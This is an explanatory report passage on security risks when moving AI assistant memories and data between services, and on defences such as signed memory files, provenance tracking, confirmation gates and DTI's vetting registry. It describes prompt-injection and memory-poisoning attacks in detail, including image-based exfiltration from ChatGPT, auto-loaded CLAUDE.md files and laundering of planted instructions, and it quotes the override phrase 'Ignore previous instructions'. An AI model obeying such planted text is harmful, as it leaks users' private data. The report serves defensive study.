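This rule would not have prevented the Drift thefts, because the attackers used each token at the service it was meant for. It may even create similar targets, because the operator of a popular MCP server could hold tokens for thousands of users.

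The token rules also apply only to servers that use authorisation, which is optional in MCP. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication, and that those that include it often don't separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. In May 2026, it also criticised the lack of binding rules on how long tokens last and when to replace them. *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of MCP's July specification, partly addresses this by requiring sign-in services to replace refresh tokens regularly for applications that cannot store a secret securely, such as those on a user's device.

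| Rule in the July 2026 specification | Status | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server accepts only tokens issued for it | Required, where the server uses authorisation | Someone using a token from one service at another | A thief uses the token at the right server |
| A proxy gets consent for each client | Required for proxies with one fixed identity | An attacker exploiting an earlier approval | The user approves the attacker's application |
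| Access tokens expire quickly | Recommended | Long use of a stolen token | The thief has the refresh token too |
| A person can refuse each tool call | Recommended | Injected instructions acting unseen | The user approves without reading |

### The Asana fault

Data can also reach the wrong party through an ordinary bug. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users at another. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to have been there from the first release, which would have put customers' data at risk for about five weeks before Asana found it on 4 June. Asana then took the server offline and corrected the code.

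Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included tasks, project details, team information, comments and uploaded files, limited to what MCP users had permission to see. The feature was opt-in, so customers who had never used it were not exposed. There is no sign that attackers exploited the fault or that anyone viewed another organisation's data.

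Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the fault. Until then, its status page gave little information. The notes copied from it in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describe the outage as "maintenance". The server returned on 17 June. Customers had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset every connection, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). This gave each organisation a chance to decide whether it still wanted the connection.

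Asana also offered customers logs of their MCP use and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. Deleting that data is hard when an assistant made the queries, because the assistant may have put another company's figures into a summary or saved them to memory, and the employee who asked the question may never have seen where they came from. Asana had logs to offer, but the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep only minimal records or none.

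UpGuard doesn't explain what caused the fault, and Asana planned to provide a formal post-mortem on request. A single missing ownership check could have caused it if Asana's server used its own credentials for many callers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open agent standards, warns that such a server is in the "classic confused-deputy position". The server can technically reach every caller's data, so it has to check on every call that the data belongs to the caller.

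### Combinations of tools, and leaks from ChatGPT

A server can follow every token rule and still be dangerous in combination with others. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains this with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else the assistant can use in the same session, and MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several companies.

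GitHub's MCP server shows how one connection can supply all three. The NSA reports that users gave it blanket access to their private and public code repositories. A compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Limiting its access to a single repository would have prevented this.

The 2024 attack on ChatGPT described on the Embrace The Red blog fits the same pattern. The untrusted content was a page or document that planted a memory, the private data was whatever the user typed afterwards, and that data left through the address of an invisible image. OpenAI broke up this combination by closing the image route in the Mac app, later keeping memory out of most chats that used connectors, and then fixing the shared-file trick that got around that restriction.

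These fixes don't move with the data. A person who imports several years of ChatGPT conversations into a new assistant immediately gives it a large store of private data, along with any text from strangers that they pasted into those conversations. If they then connect their email, the assistant also has a way to send the data out. How well the new service separates the private data, the strangers' text and the email access depends on its own engineers.

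The host is in the best position to enforce a separation because it sees every tool in the session. After the model has read outside content, the host could require the user's approval for anything that sends data out. MCP servers can help by labeling their tools as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. But a dishonest server can mislabel a tool, and the Model Context Protocol post advises developers to rely on network controls or sandboxing when they need a guarantee. Many users won't restrict the tools themselves. Only about 17% of users of GitHub's server have turned on its read-only mode.

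### OpenClaw and the local archive

OpenClaw users often give the agent their files and credentials, so it can do almost anything they can. Unlike a connector's access token, a password isn't limited to certain permissions, and the service may not be able to tell the agent from the user.

MCP is not always the safer choice, because some MCP servers run on the user's own computer with the same privileges as the application that started them, unless that application confines them. According to MCP's guidance, a malicious server could run any command or steal data. An application that offers one-click installation must show the full command and get the user's approval first, but most people can't judge whether a long command is safe.

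The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) objects that people are connecting their accounts to agents they don't control and often don't understand. It cites Willison's view that OpenClaw is the development most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle lost in 1986. As an alternative, it recommends context-use, an open-source tool from its affiliate Fabric. The user downloads an archive, such as their full ChatGPT history or Instagram stories, and the tool converts it on their own computer into context for an agent like OpenClaw. DTI says the agent can then use the full personal context "safely without accessing primary user accounts".

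An agent with only a copy of someone's Instagram stories can't post from their account, change its password or read new messages. If attackers take over the agent, they get old data but no control of that account.

Keeping OpenClaw out of a user's ChatGPT account does not protect her from a prompt injection that is already in her archive. Suppose she once pasted an email into ChatGPT containing a hidden instruction to forward all tax documents to a certain address. ChatGPT ignored the instruction, but it is still in her archive, and the conversion tool may well pass it on as part of her personal history. If she has also given OpenClaw her email password, the agent can find the tax documents and send them.

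| Risk | Agent with the account's credentials | Agent with a local archive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts in the source account through the agent | Possible | Not through the archive |
| New hostile text arrives from the account | Possible at any time | Only when the user adds a new archive |
| The agent follows an instruction in an old chat | Possible | Possible |
| The agent leaks private data through its other tools | Possible | Possible |
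| The user wants to end access | Change or cancel the credentials | Delete the archive and anything the agent saved from it |

The local archive therefore removes the risk of account takeover through the source service and reduces the chance of new injections, but any injections already in the archive remain. The archive would be much safer with an agent that had no other credentials and no way to send data out. An injection could then distort the agent's answers or memory, but couldn't make it email anyone. Such an agent would also be less useful, since people adopt OpenClaw largely because it can act for them.

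### Memory files that load other files

The danger of a converted archive also depends on where the user saves it. Agents like OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keep much of their memory in text files on the user's computer and load some of these files automatically. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how 12 such agents choose what to load and how much authority they give it.

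An agent labels each part of the context with a *role*. OpenAI, for example, uses five roles, from "system" at the top to "tool" at the bottom, and trains its models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict. Text from a web page normally has a low role and disappears when the session ends, while a memory file has a higher role and is loaded again in later sessions. Each source also has a *scope*, which may be one session, one project, or everything the user does with the agent.

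An attacker can try to give planted text more authority and a wider reach. A web page might contain an instruction to write a sentence into the project's memory file. If the agent follows it, the sentence returns whenever the user works on that project, with more authority than the page had. If the sentence also gets into the memory file in the user's home folder, the agent loads it for every project, as if it were one of the user's general preferences.

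Sometimes the agent doesn't have to write anything. When the version of Claude Code in the study opened a file in a folder, it also loaded any file there named CLAUDE.md, even if the folder came from a downloaded zip file, and gave the text the same role as the user's messages. Someone who unpacks a stranger's collection of prompts could therefore give the stranger's instructions the same standing as their own. Claude Code also loaded the descriptions of the five most recent code changes at the system level, so an attacker could submit harmless code with malicious instructions in the description.

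Li and colleagues list 16 methods of attack, including *recursive memory importing*. A memory file can import a second file, which can import a third, so people can keep their notes in several places. But someone who moves their memory files to a new agent and reads only the main one may see a harmless-looking line that points to another file and miss the malicious instructions in that file. The linked file could also change after they have checked it.

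The researchers built working attacks against all 12 agents, including OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, and found 282 sources of context that an attacker could exploit. That count doesn't show how often the attacks succeed or whether criminals have used them. The developers of Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have since released new versions to reduce the risk.

Users can also accidentally make planted text apply more widely. Someone switching agents might combine the notes from all their old projects into one file in their home folder, so that the new agent has them from the start. A line that a stranger planted in one project would then apply to every project. It is safer to keep each project's notes in that project's folder, and to read every file the notes import before starting the new agent.

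## Signed memory files that record where each entry came from

Someone who reads every memory file before switching agents still can't tell who wrote each line or whether anyone changed it after the old agent saved it. Several designs from 2026 attach that information to the memory. Of these, *Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) is aimed most directly at moving between services. Ravindran, who works at Microsoft, released it in May as an open protocol with free software.

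### What a Portable Agent Memory file contains

The file sorts memories into five kinds:

- *Episodic*: dated events, such as a request the user made.
- *Semantic*: facts, each with a confidence score.
- *Procedural*: routines the agent has learned.
- *Working*: current goals and unfinished steps.
- *Identity*: preferences, communication style and standing policies.

The software computes each entry's identifier from the entry's contents with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that gives the same string as the first.

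Each entry also lists its *parents*, the entries it came from. If the agent learned a fact from a conversation, its entry lists that conversation's identifier. These links form a graph that traces each fact back to the event behind it. The software includes the parents' identifiers in the text it hashes, so changing an old entry invalidates every later entry that depends on it.

Finally, the software hashes all the contents together and signs the result with the private key of whoever runs the agent. Anyone can check this *digital signature* with the matching public key. The receiving service recomputes every hash, checks that every listed parent exists and that the links don't form a loop, and then checks the signature.

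A user can also transfer only part of the memory, which Ravindran calls selective disclosure. To keep the history checkable, the software includes each chosen entry's parents, their parents, and so on. This may reveal more than the user intended, since sending a harmless fact like "prefers morning appointments" could also send the conversation about medical treatment that it came from. The design allows redaction, which replaces private text with a placeholder. The original signature covers the whole file, so a partial file presumably needs a new one.

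Permission tokens can limit what a particular agent does with the entries, for example by letting it read facts but not export them. But the standard file is readable text, so a recipient who already has it could ignore the limit.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

Suppose a woman's old assistant has stored three entries about her accountant. The identifiers here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

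| Entry | Contents | Parent | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event: she gave her accountant's address as ana@tax.example | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Fact: the accountant's address is ana@tax.example | 7c1e | 42b9 |
| 3 | Routine: send the tax papers to that address every April | 42b9 | e05d |

A thief gets hold of the exported file and changes the address in entry 2.

1. The contents of entry 2 now hash to 9f30, but its identifier is still 42b9, so the first check fails.
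2. The thief changes the identifier to 9f30. Entry 3 still lists 42b9 as its parent, and no entry has that identifier any more, so the second check fails.
3. The thief corrects the parent in entry 3 and recomputes that entry's identifier. The three entries now agree with one another, but the hash of the whole file has changed, so the signature check fails. Only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes.

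The thief could still sign the altered file with a different key, so the receiving service has to know in advance which public key belongs to the old assistant. Ravindran has each receiving service keep a register of trusted keys and vet organisations to decide whose keys to include.

Now suppose there is no thief, but the woman once asked the old assistant to summarise a shared document, and a hidden sentence in it gave a false new address for her accountant. The assistant saved the address as a fact, computed its identifier and signed the file as usual, so every check passes. The signature proves that the key holder signed exactly these contents, but it is no evidence that the address is correct or safe to use.

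The graph could still help if the old assistant recorded the shared document as the parent, because the new service could then trace the address to a stranger's text. But if the woman had pasted the document into the chat, the assistant might well have recorded her as the source. An assistant that records no parents can also produce a valid file, since the checks accept entries without them.

### Loading the memory into a different agent

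After the checks, the receiving software drops any entries that the agent has no permission to use. It then scores the rest for relevance to the current task:

relevance = 0.2 × recency + 0.3 × salience + 0.4 × similarity + 0.1 × depth

*Salience* is an importance score stored with the entry, *similarity* compares the entry's meaning with the task, and *depth* favours entries near the start of the graph. The software includes the full text of entries that score at least 0.7, summarises those between 0.3 and 0.7, and drops the rest. None of the four terms measures whether the author is trustworthy, so the false address could rank first when the woman asks about her tax papers.

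The software then puts markers around the memories and tells the model to treat them as facts, never as instructions. It also disables known attack phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". These are prompt-level defences, like the ones Pulipaka and colleagues tested. A model that ignores all instructions in the memory may also ignore the user's own standing preferences in the identity entries, such as "always answer in French".

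Ravindran tested transfers between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2023 or 2024. The 50 tasks involved continuing a piece of code, answering questions and finishing a plan. With the transferred memory, the new model averaged 84% to 88% of the old model's success rate, depending on the pair. With only the task description, it averaged 35%. The memory was useful, but the experiment did not compare it with a pasted summary, so it does not show that the signed format made the memory more useful.

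In the security tests, the hashes exposed all 1,000 altered fields and all 500 altered parent links, as expected from the mathematics. The filters also stopped all 200 attack texts, which belonged to four known types, such as fake role labels and disguised commands. The texts did not include plain false facts like the accountant's address.

The processing costs are small. A file with 127 entries takes up 89 KB, and loading it takes less than 13 milliseconds.

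### Memory encrypted under the user's own keys

Whoever runs the agent holds the signing key in Portable Agent Memory, whereas *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) gives that key to the user. Software on the user's device signs and encrypts each memory with keys it derives from the user's passphrase. A company that stores the encrypted memories can see their number and approximate size, but can't read them or tell who wrote them.

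Encrypting an exported file with a passphrase makes it much safer than an ordinary, readable chat archive. However, a thief who has the file can keep guessing until he finds a weak passphrase, and a user who forgets hers cannot open the file unless she has kept a recovery code.

ApertoMemory also encrypts different parts of the memory under different keys. A work assistant without the key to the health notes can't read them, whereas a permission in an unencrypted file works only if the recipient's software enforces it.

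The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Revision 02 is dated 22 July 2026 and expires on 23 January 2027. Ferro is seeking "Experimental" status for it. The IETF says people should cite drafts only as work in progress. When the revision came out, no one had independently audited the design as a whole.

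The first version of the format had a serious flaw that let someone sign a memory with their own key, claim to be the user, and still pass the check. Version 2 ties the claimed author to the key that made the signature and ignores any trust level written inside the memory. A memory counts as "self" if the user's key signed it, "trusted" if another key the user has accepted signed it, and "unverified" otherwise. An assistant must treat all memories except "self" as data, not as instructions. If the user stops accepting someone's key, all the memories that depend on it lose their trusted status at once.

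Ferro also describes a mistake in an unreleased upgrade tool, which would have re-signed old memories of unknown origin with the user's own key. A routine upgrade would have made a planted line look like the user's own memory. In such cases, the current draft requires a *custody record*, which shows that the signer took over the memory from someone else and prevents it from ever counting as "self".

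A similar problem remains when a memory first enters the system, because the draft doesn't cover how software extracts memories from conversations. If the software picks up the false address from the shared document and signs it with the woman's key, the address gets the highest level of trust. The import rules don't help with this. They let a user merge her own files but block merging a file under another identity into an existing store, so she couldn't directly add a file signed by her old provider.

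### Tags that only one provider can check

A service can also protect its memory store with a single secret key. In Sharma (2026), *SMSR*, the service uses the key to compute a tag from each memory's text, session and time, and later uses the same key to check the tag. Attackers who wrote directly to the database without the key succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests when there was no defence, and in none once the service ignored memories without valid tags.

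A second provider can't check these tags because it doesn't have the key. If the first provider shared the key, the second could forge a tag for any memory, and the tag would no longer show which of them had written it. The second provider could instead ask the first to check each memory, but this requires a competitor's help and becomes impossible if that company closes. Sharma designed SMSR for a single system and doesn't discuss transfers, but these limits follow from using one secret key to both make and check tags. Public-key signatures avoid them, since the key that checks a signature can't make one.

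Secret keys have another drawback for memories that people want to keep for years. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, and each replacement invalidates the tags on all earlier memories.

SMSR also tests hostile memories that have valid tags. When tags were the only defence and the attacker was a legitimate user who added the memory in the normal way, the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests. SMSR therefore adds a second defence. It retrieves 20 memories, answers the question five times using a random five of them each time, and has another model judge the answers. The majority verdict decides which answer the user gets.

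If one of the 20 memories is hostile, each sample has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three of the five answers, so the chance of success is at most

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. Each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. The guarantee weakens quickly as hostile memories accumulate, with the upper limit rising to 68% when three of the 20 memories are hostile.

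### Marking everything that came from outside text

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses hostile memories that an agent writes and signs itself. The MemLineage system combines signatures with a record of which memories influenced which others. Web pages and other outside documents start out as untrusted. When the agent writes a new memory, the software gives each entry in the model's context an influence score from 0 to 1. The new memory then takes the lowest trust level among the entries that score above a chosen threshold.

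A summary of a hostile web page stays untrusted, even though the agent wrote it and signed it correctly. The agent can still use the summary to answer an ordinary question. A gate blocks sensitive actions, such as payments or outgoing emails, if they rely on memory derived from outside text.

The main tests used three scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that wrote memories under an unknown key. They didn't stop a hostile memory saved under the agent's own key, or one the agent produced by summarising outside text. MemLineage stopped all three attacks and let four harmless workflows run normally. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

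Signing and checking take less than a millisecond. Scoring influence with a second model takes longer because every new memory requires another model call. Giving every entry in the context a score of 1 avoids this call but marks more memories as untrusted than necessary.

Influence scores can also fade as text is summarized repeatedly. Suppose the second model gives the hostile page a score of 0.9 for the first summary, and the score falls by 30% with each later summary, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage treats it as trusted by default. The same happens if the software fails to record a parent. Stricter settings close these gaps, but one of them also blocked a harmless workflow in which the user had stored the instruction directly. Moving memory between services can add two more rewrites to the chain,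 one at export and one at import.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses the term *laundering* for anything that hides a memory's outside origin. Summarising can do this. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat hostile text, or plant the same claim in several places so that it looks well supported. When the agent first stores a memory, Louck's remedy, *origin-bound authority*, fixes what that memory may justify. Anything derived from outside text inherits the restriction, however little the text influenced it. It can support a sensitive action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the detail, or if the user approves that specific action.

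Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% of the time against Louck's own version of lineage tracking, and never against origin-bound authority. The 47% does not measure MemLineage itself, because Louck's version loses the link to a source when an agent paraphrases it, whereas MemLineage's simplest setting should normally keep that link.

Legitimate actions went through whenever two trusted sources backed them, and other legitimate actions needed the user's approval. When other sources couldn't confirm an action, task completion fell from 96% to 77%. The defence doesn't stop a false memory from distorting an ordinary answer, and it depends on correct labels for where each memory came from. In a stress test where the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

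Louck leaves sharing between agents out of scope. A receiving service was not involved when the old assistant stored the memories, so it would have to either accept the old service's labels or treat the whole import as outside text.

### Showing the user the exact text

Under the second option, the new assistant would need a way to let useful memories through. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a confirmation gate. The main model never reads untrusted memory directly. Instead, a second model, which has no tools, searches the memory and gives the main model a reference to the relevant text. The gate then displays the exact text, its source and the user's original request, and a person or a checking model decides whether to let the main model read the text.

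The researchers proved that untrusted text can't reach a sensitive action in the single-user system without passing the gate, and they checked the proof with the proof software Lean. The proof assumes that the software labels sources correctly and displays the text faithfully.

PerMIT was tested on attacks in which a hostile email plants a memory that later makes the assistant send private data to the attacker. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and its memory software. PerMIT with a checking model stopped all of them. Even a gate that approved everything let through only 0% to 10% of attacks, so most of the protection came from keeping the main model away from the untrusted text.

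The checking models wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of the harmless items they checked in the main tests, and the gate came up about once per task. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to review the requests. Someone who gets a request with nearly every task may soon start approving them without reading them. After an approval, the agent can also reuse the same text with the same tool for a different purpose without asking again.

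PerMIT would give the woman a better chance of catching the false address than an import page does. She would see the address by itself, with the shared document listed as its source, just before the assistant used it. She might still approve it if she believed her accountant had moved. The researchers state that trust in their system means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". They consider Portable Agent Memory a complement to PerMIT because verifying a transfer doesn't control how the receiving agent acts on the memories.

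For knowledge that many people share, PerMIT can count approvals across users, so that later users don't have to review an entry that enough others have approved. In a trial with communities of up to 90 agents, an entry needed ten approvals, and none of 12 planted attack texts received that many. This wouldn't help with an accountant's address, because strangers can't know whether it is right.

### Whether assistants can use these formats

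Neither Ravindran nor Ferro reports that a major assistant reads or writes their format. The ApertoMemory draft lists only the project's own two software libraries. Anthropic's and Google's import instructions don't mention signed memory files either.

Ravindran says that any agent compatible with the Model Context Protocol can use Portable Agent Memory through its import and export tools. A user could therefore try it without waiting for the assistant's developer, but might not gain much. If the assistant keeps its memory in a closed store, it would presumably have to write out what it remembers and pass that text to the export tool. The signature would then protect the assistant's description of its memories, but the record of where each one came from would already be lost.

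The trust rules have a similar problem with copy and paste. MemLineage, origin-bound authority and PerMIT all treat what the user types as trusted, and a pasted memory list arrives as user input. Unless the receiving service identifies the list as an import, a planted line would start with the user's own authority. The service could fix this by labeling all imported text as coming from outside and asking the user to confirm an imported address or payment instruction before the assistant first acts on it. This would not require a new file format or help from the old provider.

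## Vetting the services that receive data: the Data Trust Registry

The signature on a memory file shows the receiving service who exported it. Before exporting the data, the source service has to decide whether the company asking for it is genuine and will look after it. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) built the Data Trust Registry so that many services could rely on the same vetting. The registry is a public list of services whose identity and practices DTI's reviewers have checked.

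### Why source services check who is asking

The Data Transfer Initiative's *Talking about Trust* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical photo service. Its owner offers 10,000 Robux, the currency of the gaming platform Roblox, to anyone who transfers all their photos to him, and he promises not to misuse them. A direct transfer lets users accept with one click. If he then misuses the photos, he harms the users, and the company that sent the photos suffers damage to its reputation and may face legal action.

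Facebook faced a similar problem in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on a huge number of Facebook users through a survey app. Lisa Dusseault, DTI's chief technology officer, recalled the affair in a talk to a web standards group, transcribed in W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-07-22* (2025). Facebook had a process for vetting outside developers, and the people who took the survey consented. But they also gave the app access to information about their friends, who had not consented. Neither safeguard prevented the harm, so the affair shows that vetting is necessary but has limits.

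Large platforms run their own approval processes, each with different questions. Apple's *Requesting portability of data for users*, for example, asks applicants about their business, their intended use of the data, and any risks to users that a regulator or court has identified. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Announcing DTI’s Data Trust Registry* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical startup for sharing wedding photos in India, which could easily spend a couple of years applying to Apple, Google, Amazon, Flickr and others for access to its users' albums.

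Separate vetting processes are also bad for security. Dusseault said that if one platform suspects an applicant of identity theft, there is no mechanism to alert the others in a reasonable time. Small services often lack the resources to vet anyone, so they give access to developers they know.

### What a company has to show

A company makes one confidential application, and people with experience in data security and compliance review it. The company chooses between two trust levels. The table gives the criteria DTI announced in October 2025, along with the data Meta releases at each level according to *Data Portability*, its guide for companies that want to receive user data.

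| | Trust Level 1 | Trust Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Non-sensitive personal data | More sensitive personal data |
| What reviewers check | The organisation's details, the service's identity, its privacy policy and secure communication | All of Level 1, plus an outside security audit, stronger authentication and continued protection of the data |
| What Meta releases | Photos, videos, posts, notes and events | Archives, which contain many other kinds of account data |

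Data type is a rough measure of sensitivity. Dusseault pointed out that photo libraries may include passports, driving licences and tax records, yet Meta requires only Level 1 for photos. People are less likely, though, to keep tax records on Facebook than on their phones.

The registry applies a set of questions that the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) first published in 2024 in *A third-party trust model for direct personal data transfers*. To check consent, a reviewer can ask for screenshots of what users will read. One service might tell users that transferred photos will stay private in a drafts folder, while another might add them straight to a public feed. The reviewer checks whether users know which will happen. For chat histories, the reviewer would check whether users know that the new service may train its models on their imported chats, as Google may.

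Other questions cover whether the company will use the data for anything beyond its own service, which employees and partners can see it, and whether a data protection authority has taken action against the company. Large platforms wanted DTI to ask for more, including whether the applicant plans to show advertising. DTI refused to add the advertising question because the answer reveals little about whether users can trust the service and the question might help a platform keep competitors out.

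### Looking up, renewing and withdrawing an approval

In July 2025, before any companies were connecting through the registry, Dusseault described how a source service would consult it. Suppose a man joins a new photo service and wants to move his old albums to it.

1. The new service offers to fetch the albums and sends him to the old service to sign in, using OAuth.
2. The new service identifies itself to the old one.
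3. The old service requests the new one's registry entry over an ordinary secure web connection. It can keep the reply for an hour or a day, so it doesn't have to ask again for every user.
4. The old service checks that the web domain in the entry matches the one asking for the data. An impostor with a copied logo and a similar name fails here.
5. The man approves the transfer, and the albums move.

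In Meta's transfers, the user instead starts at Meta, which obtains an access token for the receiving service and delivers the data there. The receiving service therefore doesn't need a token for the user's Facebook account, so a thief who broke into it could steal the delivered photos but couldn't get into that account. Meta holds the access token, and may also hold a refresh token that lasts for months if the user has set up daily or monthly transfers. Once all of a user's transfers have finished, Meta revokes its access if the receiving service has provided a web address for doing so.

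An approval can become outdated when a company changes its policies or its owner. With its 2024 questions, DTI suggested that approvals expire after six or 12 months, depending on the data. For the registry, it proposed an annual review combined with complaint handling. It also considered asking companies to report their own changes, which is burdensome and inexact, and using software to watch for edits to privacy policies, which would raise false alarms. If the registry relies only on annual reviews and complaints, a company could weaken its security soon after approval and go unnoticed for most of a year.

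If DTI receives enough complaints about a company, it can first add a warning to the company's entry and then remove the entry. Dusseault argued that a nonprofit can do this more easily than a platform, because a platform that cuts off a developer may appear to be suppressing a competitor.

A shared warning might also speed up the response to a breach. After the Drift thefts, the Drift Email tokens stayed valid for about eight days longer than the Salesforce tokens. A warning about Drift as a whole could have reached every platform within a day. But the registry covers personal data that users choose to transfer, so it would not have included Drift's business connections. Even where the registry applies, each platform still has to cancel the tokens itself.

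### The pilot and the companies in it

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) was already running a pilot in May 2025, with one platform and a few companies under review. When it announced the registry that October, Koodos Labs had reached Level 1 and Fabric had reached Level 2. DTI says the pilot lasts six months, presumably counting from that announcement.

In April 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) declared the registry's pilot a success and invited all businesses that work with personal data to apply (*DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot*, 2026). The pilot aimed to list at least ten companies and have one platform use the results when granting access. Meta became that platform, and DTI reported that it "far surpassed" ten companies but gave no exact number.

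DTI's announcement contains no figures on rejected applications, complaints or removals. The pilot therefore shows that a company can go from application to receiving users' data, but not how much misuse the checks prevent. Dusseault had said in 2025 that it was far too early to know which warning signs predict that a company will prove untrustworthy.

The five participants named in April do different things. Fabric and Koodos build tools for managing the personal context people give to AI, MyLize connects friends online, and Supermarketer fights fraud. Helmit, a German child safety company, has Level 2. Parents use Helmit to import a child's social media data into an AI scanner on their own device, which alerts them to signs of grooming, coercion or severe bullying without showing them every message. None of the participants is a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

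Since June 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has issued a badge to every listed service (*Launching the DTI Badge of Accreditation*, 2026). Companies don't have to display the badge, but if they do, it must link to their registry entry. Users should follow that link, because a fraudulent website can easily copy the image.

### DTI's principles for AI, and its conversation format

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) published five principles for AI services in August 2025. Its paper *The path forward for AI personal data portability* presents them mainly as a way to give users choice and control. Only the last is directly about security, though the others also affect it.

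| Principle | Effect on security |
|---|---|
| Users can download their personal data or have it sent directly to another service, in a documented, machine-readable format | A direct transfer leaves no readable archive on the user's laptop |
| Portability covers personal data, including data that customises the assistant, but not training data or model weights | It limits what moves, but the customising data is where a planted preference would be |
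| Services use an open technical specification and exchange data in both directions | Services have a common structure to check, and users can move back if the new service disappoints them |
| Services communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms | More parties can connect, so vetting matters more |
| Both parties to a direct transfer vet each other's privacy, security, transparency and authentication | This helps to catch impostors and careless recipients |

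The AI Conversation Schema is the Data Transfer Initiative's (DTI's) specification for exported chat histories. According to DTI, it defines a structure for messages, context and metadata. This could improve security by keeping different kinds of information apart. When each message has a labelled speaker and date, ordinary software can read those labels without needing a language model to interpret the file. But, as with today's archives, the labels wouldn't identify text from a stranger that the user had pasted into a chat.

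Some services may not adopt a common format. DTI observes that AI importers may be able to interpret data in any format. That would save engineers a lot of work, but it relies on a language model, which instructions planted in the data can mislead.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is also extending the registry to transfers between AI services and is still defining what the vetting should involve. In July 2026, it argued that vetting an agent usually means vetting the legal entity behind it. It cited reports that 12% to 20% of the skills (add-on capabilities) in agent repositories are malicious. In DTI's view, agents are faster to build and adopt than older software, but the responsibilities are the same: somebody ships the software, a user authorises access, and a policy should govern the data.

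This works for an agent that a company hosts. It is harder to apply to OpenClaw, which people run for themselves with add-ons from strangers. DTI says a person or company is at least legally responsible for the computer an agent runs on, but with OpenClaw that may be the user. Asking users for their own privacy policy would not protect them from a malicious add-on.

### The Human Context Protocol

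The registry helps a source service decide who may receive data, but the user may want to give each recipient only part of it. The Human Context Protocol, a proposal from Stanford, would place the user's memories behind a layer that the user controls and release them according to the requester's role, the user's consent and the purpose of the request. A travel assistant booking a flight could receive the user's preference for an aisle seat but not their conversations about an illness.

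Under Meta's rules, by contrast, a Level 2 service can receive users' archives, and its registry entry doesn't list which parts of an archive suit which task. The two approaches could complement each other. Before releasing health memories, the layer would need some assurance that the requester is a health service, which a registry could help provide.

Releasing less data reduces what a dishonest or careless recipient can leak, but the recipient could still keep the text and use it for something else. Checking role, consent and purpose also doesn't establish who wrote a memory. A false email address for the user's accountant would pass these checks and go to the assistant that needs it to send the tax papers.

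### What the vetting doesn't cover

DTI vets organisations, and a reputable organisation can pass on hostile text without knowing it. Helmit's high trust level doesn't show that the messages parents import are safe. An adult grooming a child writes some of the text that the scanner reads, and if the scanner uses a language model, that adult could write an instruction telling it to ignore the conversation. Vetting could make this problem worse if a receiving service treats text as safe because it came from an approved company.

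In its trust model, DTI advises receiving services to scan for malware and to ask senders whether the data is free of it. In September 2026, DTI also warned that prompt injection could cause agents to mishandle personal data. But malware scans aren't designed to find false memories, and a sender that had recognised one would probably have deleted it already.

Honest companies also have security failures. Salesloft and Klue were real businesses whose products customers had chosen, and an identity check would not have found the forgotten credential that let attackers into Klue. An outside audit is more likely to find such a weakness, but it can also miss one. Dusseault accepts that some bad actors will get through, and that a good company may later turn dishonest, change hands or suffer a breach. She argues that the only way to remove all risk from a large system is to stop it.

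The registry is also voluntary, and it hasn't replaced the platforms' own checks. Meta requires a registry entry but may conduct a further review, which includes its own security standards. Apple was still using its own request form in December 2025. Copying and pasting memories into Claude or Gemini bypasses the registry, because the source service never receives a request from the new one.

Large companies both use this system and help run it. Meta is a founding member of the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), Google is helping to shape the registry, and DTI's partners pay dues. DTI says in *DTI Response Smart Data Opportunities* that it is not a trade association and doesn't speak for any individual partner. Its refusal to ask about advertising is some evidence of independence. But Dusseault said DTI had deliberately kept its checks very close to those of the large platforms so that the platforms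 would feel safe handing the work over. In 2025, DTI was applying for grants and considering usage-based fees, while trying to avoid charges that would keep small companies out.

### When vetting becomes a reason to refuse

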